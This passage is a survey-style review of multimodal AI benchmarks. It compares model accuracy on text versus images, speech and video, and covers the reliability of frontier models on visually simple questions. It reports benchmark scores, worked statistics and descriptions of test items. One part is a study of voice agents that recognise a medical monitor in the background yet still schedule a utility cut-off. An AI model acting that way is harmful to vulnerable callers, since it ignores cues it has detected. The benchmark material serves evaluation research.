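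The researchers also tested the models with pictures of something other than text. They asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, shown as a photograph of a board, a drawn diagram or a written description. All six models tested did best with the description. GPT-5-mini scored 96.4% with the description, 94.0% with the diagram and 61.5% with the photograph. Guessing would give about 50%.

### Resolution, colour and font

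REST+ extends the test by making ten pictures of each of 1,085 MMLU questions. Nine combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured letters. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to every version of 67.6% of the questions, compared with 85.8% for the MMLU questions in REST. Some of that drop comes from requiring up to eleven answers to agree instead of three. InternVL3-14B was the most consistent model, at 72.1%.

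Low resolution mainly makes the text harder to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the text perfectly from 94.3% of the pictures at 200 dots per inch, but from only 57.4% at 50. On the pictures it copied perfectly, its accuracy in answering the questions hardly changed, going from 83.6% to 82.1%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell somewhat more on the pictures it copied perfectly, from 87.5% to 84.0%.

The different resolutions also help to rule out input length as the explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-32B uses an average of 142 tokens for a question as text and about 105 for one as a picture at 50 dots per inch, and it scored 80.0% with text and 81.8% with pictures. InternVL3-14B uses about ten times as many tokens for a picture as for the text, and was equally accurate with both.

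The finding on colour is weaker than it looks. Every model scored higher with at least one colour than with black, and 13 of the 15 did better with red. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, so the red score comes from about 180 questions, while the black score covers the whole set. All the models were given the same questions in red, so if those questions happened to be easy, most models would score higher with red even if colour had no effect. With samples this small, the best of six colours would usually beat black by chance. A fair test would show each question in every colour.

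Studies disagree about how much the font affects accuracy. Van Sprang and colleagues found that most models' accuracy varied by less than two points between their three fonts. Sun and colleagues found differences of up to 38 points, with the largest losses for a font that imitates handwriting. They suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy and the earlier study measured consistency, but the earlier study also reports accuracy by font, so the choice of fonts is a more likely reason. The two models that Sun and colleagues checked misread at most 6.1% of the words in the handwriting font, so misreading explains only part of the loss.

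Sun and colleagues also tested models with pages from real documents. On questions about scientific articles, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text and 77.3% with images of the pages. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored 97.5% with text and 94.0% with screenshots. They think images of scientific pages work well because models see many such documents in training. The images also show layout that the plain text lacks, so the two versions don't contain exactly the same information.

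### Similar vectors and consistent answers

The remaining part of the REST study looks inside the models. Researchers also use "modality gap" for the distance between a model's internal vectors for text and for images. "Embedding gap" is a clearer name for that distance, because it can't be confused with the difference in accuracy. Van Sprang and colleagues asked whether models with more similar vectors also give more consistent answers. They used 1,000 labelled photographs and proceeded as follows:

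1. Give the model a photograph, such as one of a dog, and separately the typed word "dog". (In another version, a picture of the written word replaces the photograph.)
2. At each layer of the network, average the vectors for the image's tokens, and do the same for the word's tokens.
3. Compare every image with all 1,000 labels by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. An image counts as a match if its own label is the most similar.
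4. Calculate the share of matches at each layer, and take the highest share as the model's score. Then repeat the comparison from labels to images.

Models with higher scores tended to have a higher RER. The analysis covers at most eleven models, all with public weights, and a better model could easily do well on both measures without one causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues leave open whether making the vectors more similar would make the answers more consistent. Their score also doesn't measure distance directly, since each image could be closest to its own label even if all the image vectors were far from all the text vectors.

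### TokenSwap: pictures in place of words

REST mostly uses pictures of text. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces some of the words in a typed question with pictures of the things they name. In a question about playing cards, for instance, pictures replace the words "cards" and "aces". The benchmark has 1,516 MMLU questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

An image generator made the pictures that replaced words in the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then filtered the questions, keeping only those it could answer as typed text, could not answer with the replaced words missing, and could answer again when captions replaced the pictures. The replaced words therefore mattered to the answer, and at least one model could get enough of their meaning from the pictures.

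All 42 models scored lower when the question was given as an image than when it was given as text. The average gap was 19.6 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gap, 4.2 points, falling from 92.5% to 88.4%. InternVL2-8B had the largest, 47.4 points, falling from 76.7% to 29.4%, so it gave 62% fewer correct answers. Hua and colleagues print these gaps with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with images, 92.6%.

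The gap also grew with the number of pictures. Across nine models, it averaged 13.5 points for questions with one picture and around 20 for questions with more. Two controls on the same nine models help explain why. In the first, the question stays fully typed but comes with blank white images the same size as the pictures, so the input is just as long. In the second, each picture shows a written word instead of the thing it names.

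| Model | Text | Text and blank images | Pictures of words | Pictures of things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Blank images changed no model's accuracy by more than a point, so longer input isn't the cause. For seven of the nine models, most of the loss appeared only with pictures of things. The strongest models could read a pictured word in the middle of a sentence almost as well as a typed one. LLaVA-OV-7B, an older open model, lost nearly everything when any kind of image replaced a word. The term "modality gap" therefore covers different weaknesses in different models.

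The size of the smallest gap is uncertain. When Hua and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the filter instead, the gap for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points and the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 5.7 to 8.1. The nine models they retested stayed in the same order. The source of the pictures also affected scores, which averaged 4.6 points lower with pictures found on the web than with generated ones on a matched set of 376 questions.

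Pictures are also less precise than words. Two people picked the meaning of 213 of the pictures from four options and were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. With four or five pictures per question, many questions could contain one that a person would misinterpret. Nobody measured how well people answer the complete questions with pictures, so some of the gap, perhaps most of it for the best models, may come from information that the pictures don't convey.

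### History: IsoBench and SEAM

IsoBench (2024) was an early benchmark that presented the same problems in several forms. Models frequently do better with text in studies of this kind, according to *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026). SEAM (2025) uses fields that have standard notations in both text and images, such as chess, chemistry, music and graph theory. Hua and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 63.5% on SEAM with text and 48.2% with images.

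Across eight models, the modality gaps on SEAM and TokenSwap had almost no correlation (−0.03), although the accuracies themselves were strongly correlated. InternVL2.5-8B did slightly better with images than with text on SEAM but lost 37 points with images on TokenSwap. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming a model's modality gap is the same for every task.

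### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

For pictures of text, the gap had nearly closed in at least one leading model by the end of 2025. Sun and colleagues found GPT-5.2 within 1.4 points of its text accuracy on four of their five benchmarks with artificial pictures of text, including 81.3% with text and 80.1% with images on graduate-level science questions. (They report the fifth, a small set of programming tasks, separately because its scores vary too much.)

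TokenSwap covers several generations of OpenAI's models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

| Model | Text | Pictures | Gap in points | Errors with pictures for each error with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 76.1 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 90.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 | 4.0 |

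Later models make fewer mistakes with both text and images, but they still make several times as many with images. The last column compares the number of errors, and the relative difference shows no downward trend. The gap in percentage points shrank by more than half, but a gap measured that way has to shrink as both scores approach 100%.

Models that reason before answering tend to have a smaller gap between their text and image scores. The gap averaged 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the rest. This may be partly because reasoning models are often newer and stronger in general, but the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B also had a larger gap (21.1 points) than the reasoning version (12.0). Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably narrow the gap. Among open models without reasoning, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gap only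 2.8 points smaller. Changes to the training data can also narrow the gap.

Two paired comparisons from autumn 2026 include newer models, though not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. In *ChemArgus*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models difficult chemistry problems with figures. The text version replaces each figure with a written description. The scores below are percentages of the available marks, with differences calculated before rounding.

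| Model | Text | Images | Advantage of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.5 | 53.8 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 34.5 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 36.0 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 29.8 | 23.2 | 6.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.4 | 33.8 | −0.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.2 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 48.5 | −2.0 |

Four of the models, including the strongest in the test, still did clearly better with text. The three small advantages for images may be noise, since Guo and colleagues report one score per condition without a margin of error. The descriptions already contain what a competent reader would extract from the figure, so the gap here includes the difficulty of interpreting a chemical diagram. The gap also depends on how the problem is posed. When Claude Opus 5 answered one part at a time and received the correct answer to the previous part, it did better with images (64.9%) than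 with text (61.7%).

In Ferrara's benchmark, from November 2026, models look at drawings of chain reactions with balls, ramps and dominoes and say which of the people in the scene will be hit. The drawings come in nearly identical pairs in which one person is hit in only one of the two, so a model that gives the same answer for both is right about that person half the time. On 124 drawings, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were right about that person 57% to 59% of the time with the picture and 60% to 64% with exact coordinates as text. This small gap is weak evidence that text helps, because the models could barely do the task in either form. When the prompt also explained the calculation that decides the outcome, the same models scored 82% to 91% with pictures and 79% to 86% with text, so text gave them no advantage once they could do the task.

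## Hearing, and questions that need sound and sight together

Researchers measure a modality gap for speech too, by comparing models' answers to typed questions with their answers to recordings of the same words. A recording can also contain things that a transcript of the words leaves out, such as a frightened tone or a beeping machine. Some questions require both sound and a picture to answer.

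### The same question typed and spoken

The gap was large in 2024. *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (Artificial Analysis, 2024) used synthetic voices to record 1,000 questions about logic, navigation and counting. GPT-4o answered 92% of the typed questions correctly, while the version that listens and speaks answered 66% of the recorded ones correctly. The score was 74% when the questions were typed and the answers spoken, so trouble with hearing can't have been the whole cause.

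The test is now nearly solved. StepAudio 3 Realtime scores 99.7%, the highest of the 44 models on the company's undated *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. A text score can't exceed 100%, so this model can lose at most 0.3 points by hearing the questions instead of reading them. The Astra version of GPT-Live-1, an OpenAI voice model, scores 90.1%, but the leaderboard has no text score to compare that with.

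Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*. GPT-5 solved 74.8% of 115 competition mathematics problems as text, while GPT-realtime, a voice model from the same company, solved 6.1% of the spoken versions. But these are different models, and GPT-realtime has to start talking almost at once. Lin and colleagues say their comparison can't isolate the effect of speech.

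*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (November 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It tested six models on 354 conversations each, once with the user's words as text and once as speech. The text keeps every hesitation and false start, so the words are identical. The user speaks about five times per conversation, and the researchers grade the model's last reply. To pass, the model has to remember an earlier fact, keep to an earlier instruction, stay consistent or follow a correction, such as when a speaker changes the amount of butter in a recipe and then changes it back. The scores below are the percentage of conversations in which the reply met every criterion, averaged over ten languages, with differences calculated before rounding.

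| Model | Text | Speech | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | −31.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | −8.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | −6.9 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4 | 42.4 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1 | 38.1 | −2.0 |

Meta's Muse-Spark was the best of the six models with text and the worst with speech. Qwen3.8 Omni scored almost as well with speech as with text. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen. The gap also depends on the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.8 points lower with speech than with text in English, and 14.7 points lower in Chinese. The English recordings are of people and those in other languages are synthetic, which may contribute to that difference.

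The researchers then had each model transcribe the speech and replaced some of the recordings with its transcripts. Muse-Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more when the transcripts replaced the user's earlier remarks than when they replaced the latest one. There are about four earlier remarks for each latest one, so the difference may be due to the amount of sound replaced rather than its position. Either way, these models could extract useful words from the recordings but used them less well as sound than as text. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern with word problems presented as pictures.

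Other models show little or no gap between speech and text. In *IHBench* (2026), a test of whether voice agents can resume a task after an interruption, six Gemini set-ups did as well with speech as with text, to within two points. For nine set-ups with open models, the task completion rate was about 8 points lower with speech.

### Listening directly or transcribing first

An older way to build a voice assistant is a pipeline, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and a text model answers the transcript. If a pipeline beats a model that processes the sound directly, and both contain the same language model, weak reasoning can't explain the difference.

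*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model from 2025. It used exam questions (SpeechMMLU) and reasoning puzzles (BBH).

| Input | Exam questions | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Speech, directly | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Speech, transcribed first | 59.2 | 67.4 |

Transcribing first helped with the puzzles and hurt with the exam questions. The speech recogniser got only about 3% of the words wrong in a sample of the exam questions, so the way the transcript presented the answer options may also have mattered. Most of the gap on the puzzles came from one type, in which the model follows a chain of statements about who is lying. Its accuracy on these fell from 89.6% as text to 52.0% as speech, close to guessing, while on navigation puzzles it scored 58.0% in both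 forms. The gap in total scores again understates how inconsistent the model was. Of 1,000 puzzles, it solved 233 only as text and 107 only as speech, so the form of the question decided the result for about a third of them.

Some models that take in sound directly behave much like pipelines. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared the open model Ultravox with a pipeline containing the same language model. When both put a news story under the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In another test, both turned the word "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York City instead of Toronto.

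Studies disagree on whether noise hurts direct models more than pipelines. When Billa added a babble of voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, while a pipeline lost 2.6. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), the direct model did better at every noise level, and its lead was largest in the heaviest noise. A pipeline's recogniser has to output particular words, and the text model can't undo its mistakes. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", so the pipeline chose the wrong action. The direct model often recovered the meaning in such cases, but it sometimes got details wrong, and in one request it replaced "rap" with "rock".

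All these direct models are old or small. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) tested a newer one, Gemini 3 Flash. The model identified what a speaker wanted in 80.1% of recordings, compared with 83.6% from perfect transcripts and 78.5% from a speech recogniser's transcripts.

### What a transcript leaves out

Many benchmarks for hearing contain questions that a model can answer from the words alone. If someone says "I am so happy", a model can name the emotion without hearing the tone. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured how much the original sound adds to the words. They transcribed each recording, had a synthetic voice read the transcript, and gave the model the same question with either the original or the synthetic version. The synthetic version keeps the words but loses the speaker's voice, the intonation and the background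 sound. The recording gain is the accuracy with the original minus the accuracy with the synthetic version.

| What the question is about | Open models: accuracy | Open models: gain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words | 76.9 | about 0 | 90.2 | about 0 |
| The whole recording (speaker, emotion, scene) | 46.7 | 9.8 | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Patterns within it (stress, pitch) | 33.5 | 3.1 | 75.4 | 26.4 |

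The figures for open models are averages over 19 models, which gained almost nothing from the original recording on questions about stress and pitch. Because a synthetic voice also differs from a natural one in quality, Peng and colleagues tested adding the recording to its transcript and found similar gains. The weakness can arise after the first stages of hearing. In Gemma-4 12B, a simple classifier could use the model's early internal vectors to tell which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch with up to 97.9% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

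Newer models have improved at this, though a difference remains. *MuLA-Bench* (2026) tests models with questions about long recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.1% on questions about meaning and 26.6% on questions about sound, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79.1% and 55.3%. All ten models tested did worse on sound than on meaning. The benchmark counts missing answers as wrong, which may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much worse here than in Peng and colleagues' evaluation.

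Sounds other than speech are harder still. On a collection of environmental sounds in MSEB, a small specialist system called LAION CLAP had a mean average precision of 0.43, compared with 0.22 for Gemini 3 Flash. This measure is high when a system ranks the correct labels above the incorrect ones. On another measure, which also rewards finding more of the sounds present, the larger Gemini models could beat the specialist.

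### RAIL: a profile of hearing, with people for comparison

GPT-5's full marks for speech recognition and zero for rhythm suggested that hearing has a profile of its own. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, drew such profiles for 26 models in June 2026. They based their 32 tasks on CHC theory and grouped them into five dimensions:

- Auditory processing covers speech sounds, rhythm, pitch, music, distorted speech and the direction a sound comes from.
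- Reasoning includes spoken arithmetic and puzzles in which sounds stand for operations. A sniff might mean "reverse the list" and a cough "duplicate it".
- Memory ranges from recalling words in a conversation to remembering patterns of sound without words.
- Processing efficiency measures how briefly a model reasons before it gets simple questions right.
- Knowledge links sounds to facts, such as what a machine does.

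The full test has 5,306 questions. For the human comparison, 24 adults with normal hearing each answered about 100 questions from a subset of 640 (20 per task), and the researchers scored the models on the same subset. The ranks below show where people would place among the models.

| Dimension | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory processing | 64.0 | 61.0 | 1 |
| Processing efficiency | 68.7 | 65.5 | 1 |
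| Knowledge | 66.8 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Memory | 61.5 | 83.2 | 13 |
| Reasoning | 55.7 | 88.9 | 18 |
| Overall | 63.3 | 76.8 | 7 |

People outperformed the models at hearing sounds accurately but fell behind when they had to remember or reason about what they had heard. This reverses the usual expectation that listening is easy and reasoning is hard. But the conditions favoured the models. People could play each clip only once and couldn't easily write down intermediate steps. A model has the tokens for the whole clip in its context window while it answers, and many of the models can write out their reasoning.

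People rank 13th in memory but would rank 7th without one task, in which listeners hear a conversation interrupted by a burst of unrelated words and then have to list those words. People scored 26.5% on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.4%. In the one memory task about sounds without words, people scored 53.2% and no model exceeded 45%. RAIL therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that models are good at keeping track of spoken words and poor at keeping track of other sounds.

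People's first place in auditory processing is also less secure than it looks. They lead Gemini 3.1 Pro by three points, and with about 20 questions per task, one question is worth roughly five points on that task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on four of the seven tasks, including absolute pitch. People did better than every model at separating overlapping speech sounds (54.2% against 38.9% for the best model), judging rhythm (75.7% against 66.7%) and locating sounds (54.8% against 47.1%). Jin and colleagues report a *p*-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the human lead. That is the chance of 26 coins all landing heads, so the calculation treats the models as 26 independent tests. But the models all faced the same questions and were compared with the same 24 people, and another group of that size might have scored several points lower.

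Efficiency is measured in different units for models and people. A model's score is its average accuracy under every limit from 0 to 50 reasoning tokens, while a person's is the average under every limit from 0 to 60 seconds after the clip. A person who always answers correctly after six seconds gets 90%, but would get 80% if the limits stopped at 30 seconds. First place in efficiency therefore means little, but it affects the overall ranking, where people would be 9th instead of 7th if only the other four dimensions were averaged.

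### Noticing a sound and acting on it

A model can identify a sound and still answer as if it had only read the words. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested this with 183 imaginary phone calls in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes what the agent should do. In one call, a customer calmly agrees to a power cut-off on Friday. In one version, a medical monitor beeps in the background, and utility rules then require the agent to put the cut-off on hold. Mangla gave this call to 28 systems and looked closely at four of the best. All four identified the monitor when asked, but three scheduled the cut-off anyway and none applied the hold.

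Across all the calls where the sound gave reason to protect the caller, the 28 systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time. A pipeline that read only a transcript did so 58% of the time, so hearing the call helped only a little. The four leading systems recognised most cues about as often as volunteers did. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise their average score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28. These systems followed the words alone in 6% of cases when they had recognised panic, gasping or grief, but in 52% when they had recognised quieter states such as confusion or resignation.

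A further experiment described the caller's voice in words. On emotional calls where the instructions didn't state the relevant rule, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly 40% of the time. Given the rule and a description of the voice, it reached 83%. A text-only model given just the description reached 76%, more than any system achieved from the sound alone. The descriptions came from the test's own specification, so they were better than a real listener could provide. Most of the voices are synthetic, and Mangla chose the analyses of cues and states after looking at the data.

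### Questions that need sound and sight

The phone calls require a model to combine words with other sounds. Audio-visual benchmarks require it to combine sound with video, and the usual way to check this is to remove one of the two. *MMOU* (2026) reports the following accuracy on multiple-choice questions about long real-world videos.

| Model | Both | Video only | Sound only | Gain over the better single source |
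|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 36.3 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 0.0 |

The Gemini models gained about 18 points from having both sound and video, while Qwen3-Omni gained nothing. But on questions without answer options, Qwen3-Omni scored much higher with both (2.81) than with video alone (1.62), so it can make some use of the two together.

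A model could make a gain like Gemini's without combining sound and video. Suppose it can answer 35.1% of the questions from the sound alone and 39.9% from the video alone, and that the two groups overlap only by chance. If it always used the right source, it would answer 1 − (0.649 × 0.601), or 61%, which is more than the 57.5% Gemini scored. To show that a question needs both sources, testers have to check that the model gets it wrong with each one alone.

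Other benchmarks show smaller gains. In October 2025, *XModBench* (2025) found that sound was the hardest input and that adding it to vision helped only modestly. A year later, all 12 models in *SAVU-BENCH* (2026) did better on spatial questions with both sources than with either alone, but removing the video lowered scores by only 4.3 points on average, and removing the sound by 3.5. The printed scores are all multiples of 1/81, which suggests that there were 81 questions, so each loss would amount to three or four questions. *OmniReasoning* (2026), whose questions require chains of evidence, gives the clearest support for combining sound and sight. Three advanced models did better with both sources than with either one, whether the chains were short or long.

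Extra input can also lower performance. In one *OmniAssistBench* (2026) task, an assistant has to speak up at the right moment, and all four models tested on it did better without sound. With sound, they tended to mistake background speech for new instructions and lose track of the original request. In *OmniGUI* (2026), where models operate a smartphone, surrounding sound and video lowered one of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores from 49.9% to 40.8%. But on tasks that depend on sound and video, Gemini 3 Pro lost 10.5 points without them.

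### Separating failed combination from failed perception

In the earlier example, a photograph shows three numbered, coloured doors and a voice names the colour of the door hiding the key. A model that correctly answers a separate question about each part may still get one part wrong while working on the full question. A stricter test keeps the full question the same but presents the colour as speech or text, and the doors as a photograph or a typed list with entries such as "green, 7", making four versions.

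Suppose that two models answer 100 questions of this kind, with different colours and numbers each time. The figures are invented.

| Colour | Doors | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | Typed | 100 | 100 |
| Spoken | Typed | 95 | 95 |
| Typed | Photograph | 90 | 65 |
| Spoken | Photograph | 62 | 62 |

Both models can solve the puzzle, since they make no mistakes when everything is typed. Both get 62 right with the original recording and photograph. If mishearing and misreading are independent, and lucky guesses are rare, the expected score is the product of the scores in the two middle rows. For model B that is 0.95 × 0.65, or about 62%, which matches its actual score and suggests that its errors come mostly from misreading the photograph. For model A the expected score is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, which leaves roughly 24 of its 38 errors unexplained. Model A handles either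 the recording or the photograph well when the other is typed, but makes many more mistakes when it has to use both together.

If a model gets the first three versions of a question right and the last one wrong, this suggests that it failed to combine sound and sight. A single result like this may be an accident, so testers would repeat the question several times and vary the wording.

### When the sources disagree

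Another way to find out which source a model relies on is to give it two that contradict each other. The question has to make clear which source the answer should come from. For example, if it asks what the speaker said, an answer taken from a false caption is wrong.

Models sometimes follow text that contradicts a recording, even when they can understand the recording. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), four models answered 77% to 97% of questions correctly from the recording alone, but all of them sometimes followed a typed text that contradicted it. Gemini was the most accurate from the recording alone, at 97.2%, but still followed the text in 16.6% of the conflicts. The models did this far less often when a transcript replaced the recording, so a general habit of trusting the contradictory text can't explain it.

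Earlier studies reported a similar preference for captions over images, but *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) questions how to interpret it. Some experiments changed the order of the caption and image in the prompt, or the instructions, along with the form of the evidence. When the researchers swapped the order of a user's description and a conflicting image or recording, models from several families changed their judgments. Some of the apparent preference for text may therefore be a preference for a position in the prompt. A fair test would present each pair in both orders.

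When sound and image conflict, models often follow the image. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), which counts an answer as correct if it follows the sound, a model without special training followed the image on 56.6% of 510 conflicting items and the sound on 42.8%. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, favored the image much more strongly. When *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested it on videos with the wrong soundtrack, it answered questions about the picture as well as before, but its accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1% and 4%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lost accuracy on both kinds of question, so it didn't simply ignore one source.

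Most models scored higher in *AVI-Bench* (2026) when the misleading source was removed, so they could often have answered from the other source. The two sources can even be parts of the same recording. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) describes tests in which the speaker's words contradict the tone of voice or the background noise. A transcript would contain only the words, which are the misleading part.

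## Visual tasks that people find easy

Some questions about pictures, such as the one about the coffee mugs, have no text version, so researchers have to compare models with people instead. The mug question comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The exam has 544 questions, 316 with an image and 228 with text only, and Kelly and colleagues gave it to 18 models.

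### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They sorted such mistakes into 23 narrow skills, among them counting objects, naming colours and following arrows, and then wrote new questions in five stages:

1. They wrote a first question, the seed, and tried it four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept it only if at least one model failed at least once, and if reviewers found it simple, relatable and shocking for a model to get wrong. This gave 321 seeds.
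2. They wrote four variants of each seed, with the same task but different names, wording or pictures. Each variant also had to defeat at least one model, this time from a panel of seven. They managed this for 315 seeds.
3. Four people answered each seed with nothing but pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. If fewer than three of them got it right, the whole family of questions went. That left 251.
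4. An audit removed another 115 families because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults.
5. They dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, which left four questions in each.

In one family, the seed task is to give the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants cover the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard.

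The fourth stage removed almost half of the families that had already passed the human check. Researchers who search for questions that models get wrong also collect flawed questions, and some of these may have survived the audit.

### Right once and right sixteen times

Each model answered every question six times. From the six answers, Kelly and colleagues calculate two kinds of score. The first, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* answers drawn from the six is right. The second, pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* are right. If *c* of the six answers are right, and C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *a*, then:

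pass@*k* = 1 − C(6 − *c*, *k*) / C(6, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(6, *k*)

With *k* = 1, both are simply the share of right answers. With *k* = 4 they differ widely.

| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

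The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores. This is a harsh standard. A model that is correct on 23 of 24 attempts at a family's questions has a single-try accuracy of 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is only 33.3%.

The measure can also show whether failures cluster. Gemini 4 Carbon had an average pass^4 of 93.8% on single questions. It would pass 77.4% of the families (0.938⁴) if its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, and 93.8% if it always failed either all four or none. It passed 80.5%, much closer to the figure for independent failures.

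Kelly and colleagues conclude that models usually have the ability to do these tasks but use it inconsistently. They point out that the best models get at least one of the sixteen answers right in almost every family. But a model can reach 100% on that measure by solving one picture in a family and failing the other three every time. The scattered failures rule out a complete inability to count, for example, but they are compatible with a poor ability to count, which would show up in some pictures and not in others.

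The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% with one try and 97.9% with the best of four, so inconsistency between tries accounts for almost none of its errors. It got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong on all four tries.

Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions got 11 wrong answers between them. Either something about that picture must be hard for models in general, or the reference answer must be doubtful. The family passed the audit, but the four people had answered only the seeds, so nobody knows how many people would get that variant right.

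### What the models scored

The table shows eight of the 18 models at their highest reasoning effort. The last three columns give family pass^4, first for all questions and then for two of the four categories.

| Model | Single try | All sixteen right | Mathematical and symbolic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
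| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 68.9 | 93.3 | 47.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 41.6 | 70.3 | 26.1 |

The first five models in the table are the most reliable of the 18, averaging 85.8%. The top score was still 92.4% on 4 December, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

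GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability was 8.0 points lower on families with images than on families with text only. Given its overall score, that means about 89% with images and 97% with text only. The difference amounts to roughly six families, so chance could account for a good part of it. The drop was 44.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 45.5 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Hydrogen's drop is more striking because it must have passed about 95% of the text families, nearly as many as the best model, but only about half of those with images. These differences are not modality gaps in the sense used for paired questions, because the image and text families contain different questions.

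Requiring sixteen right answers also makes the differences look larger. If failures within a family are independent, taking the fourth root of a family score undoes some of this. Hydrogen's 93.3% and 47.9% then become about 98% and 83% per question, so it is still much weaker with pictures but fails far fewer than half of them.

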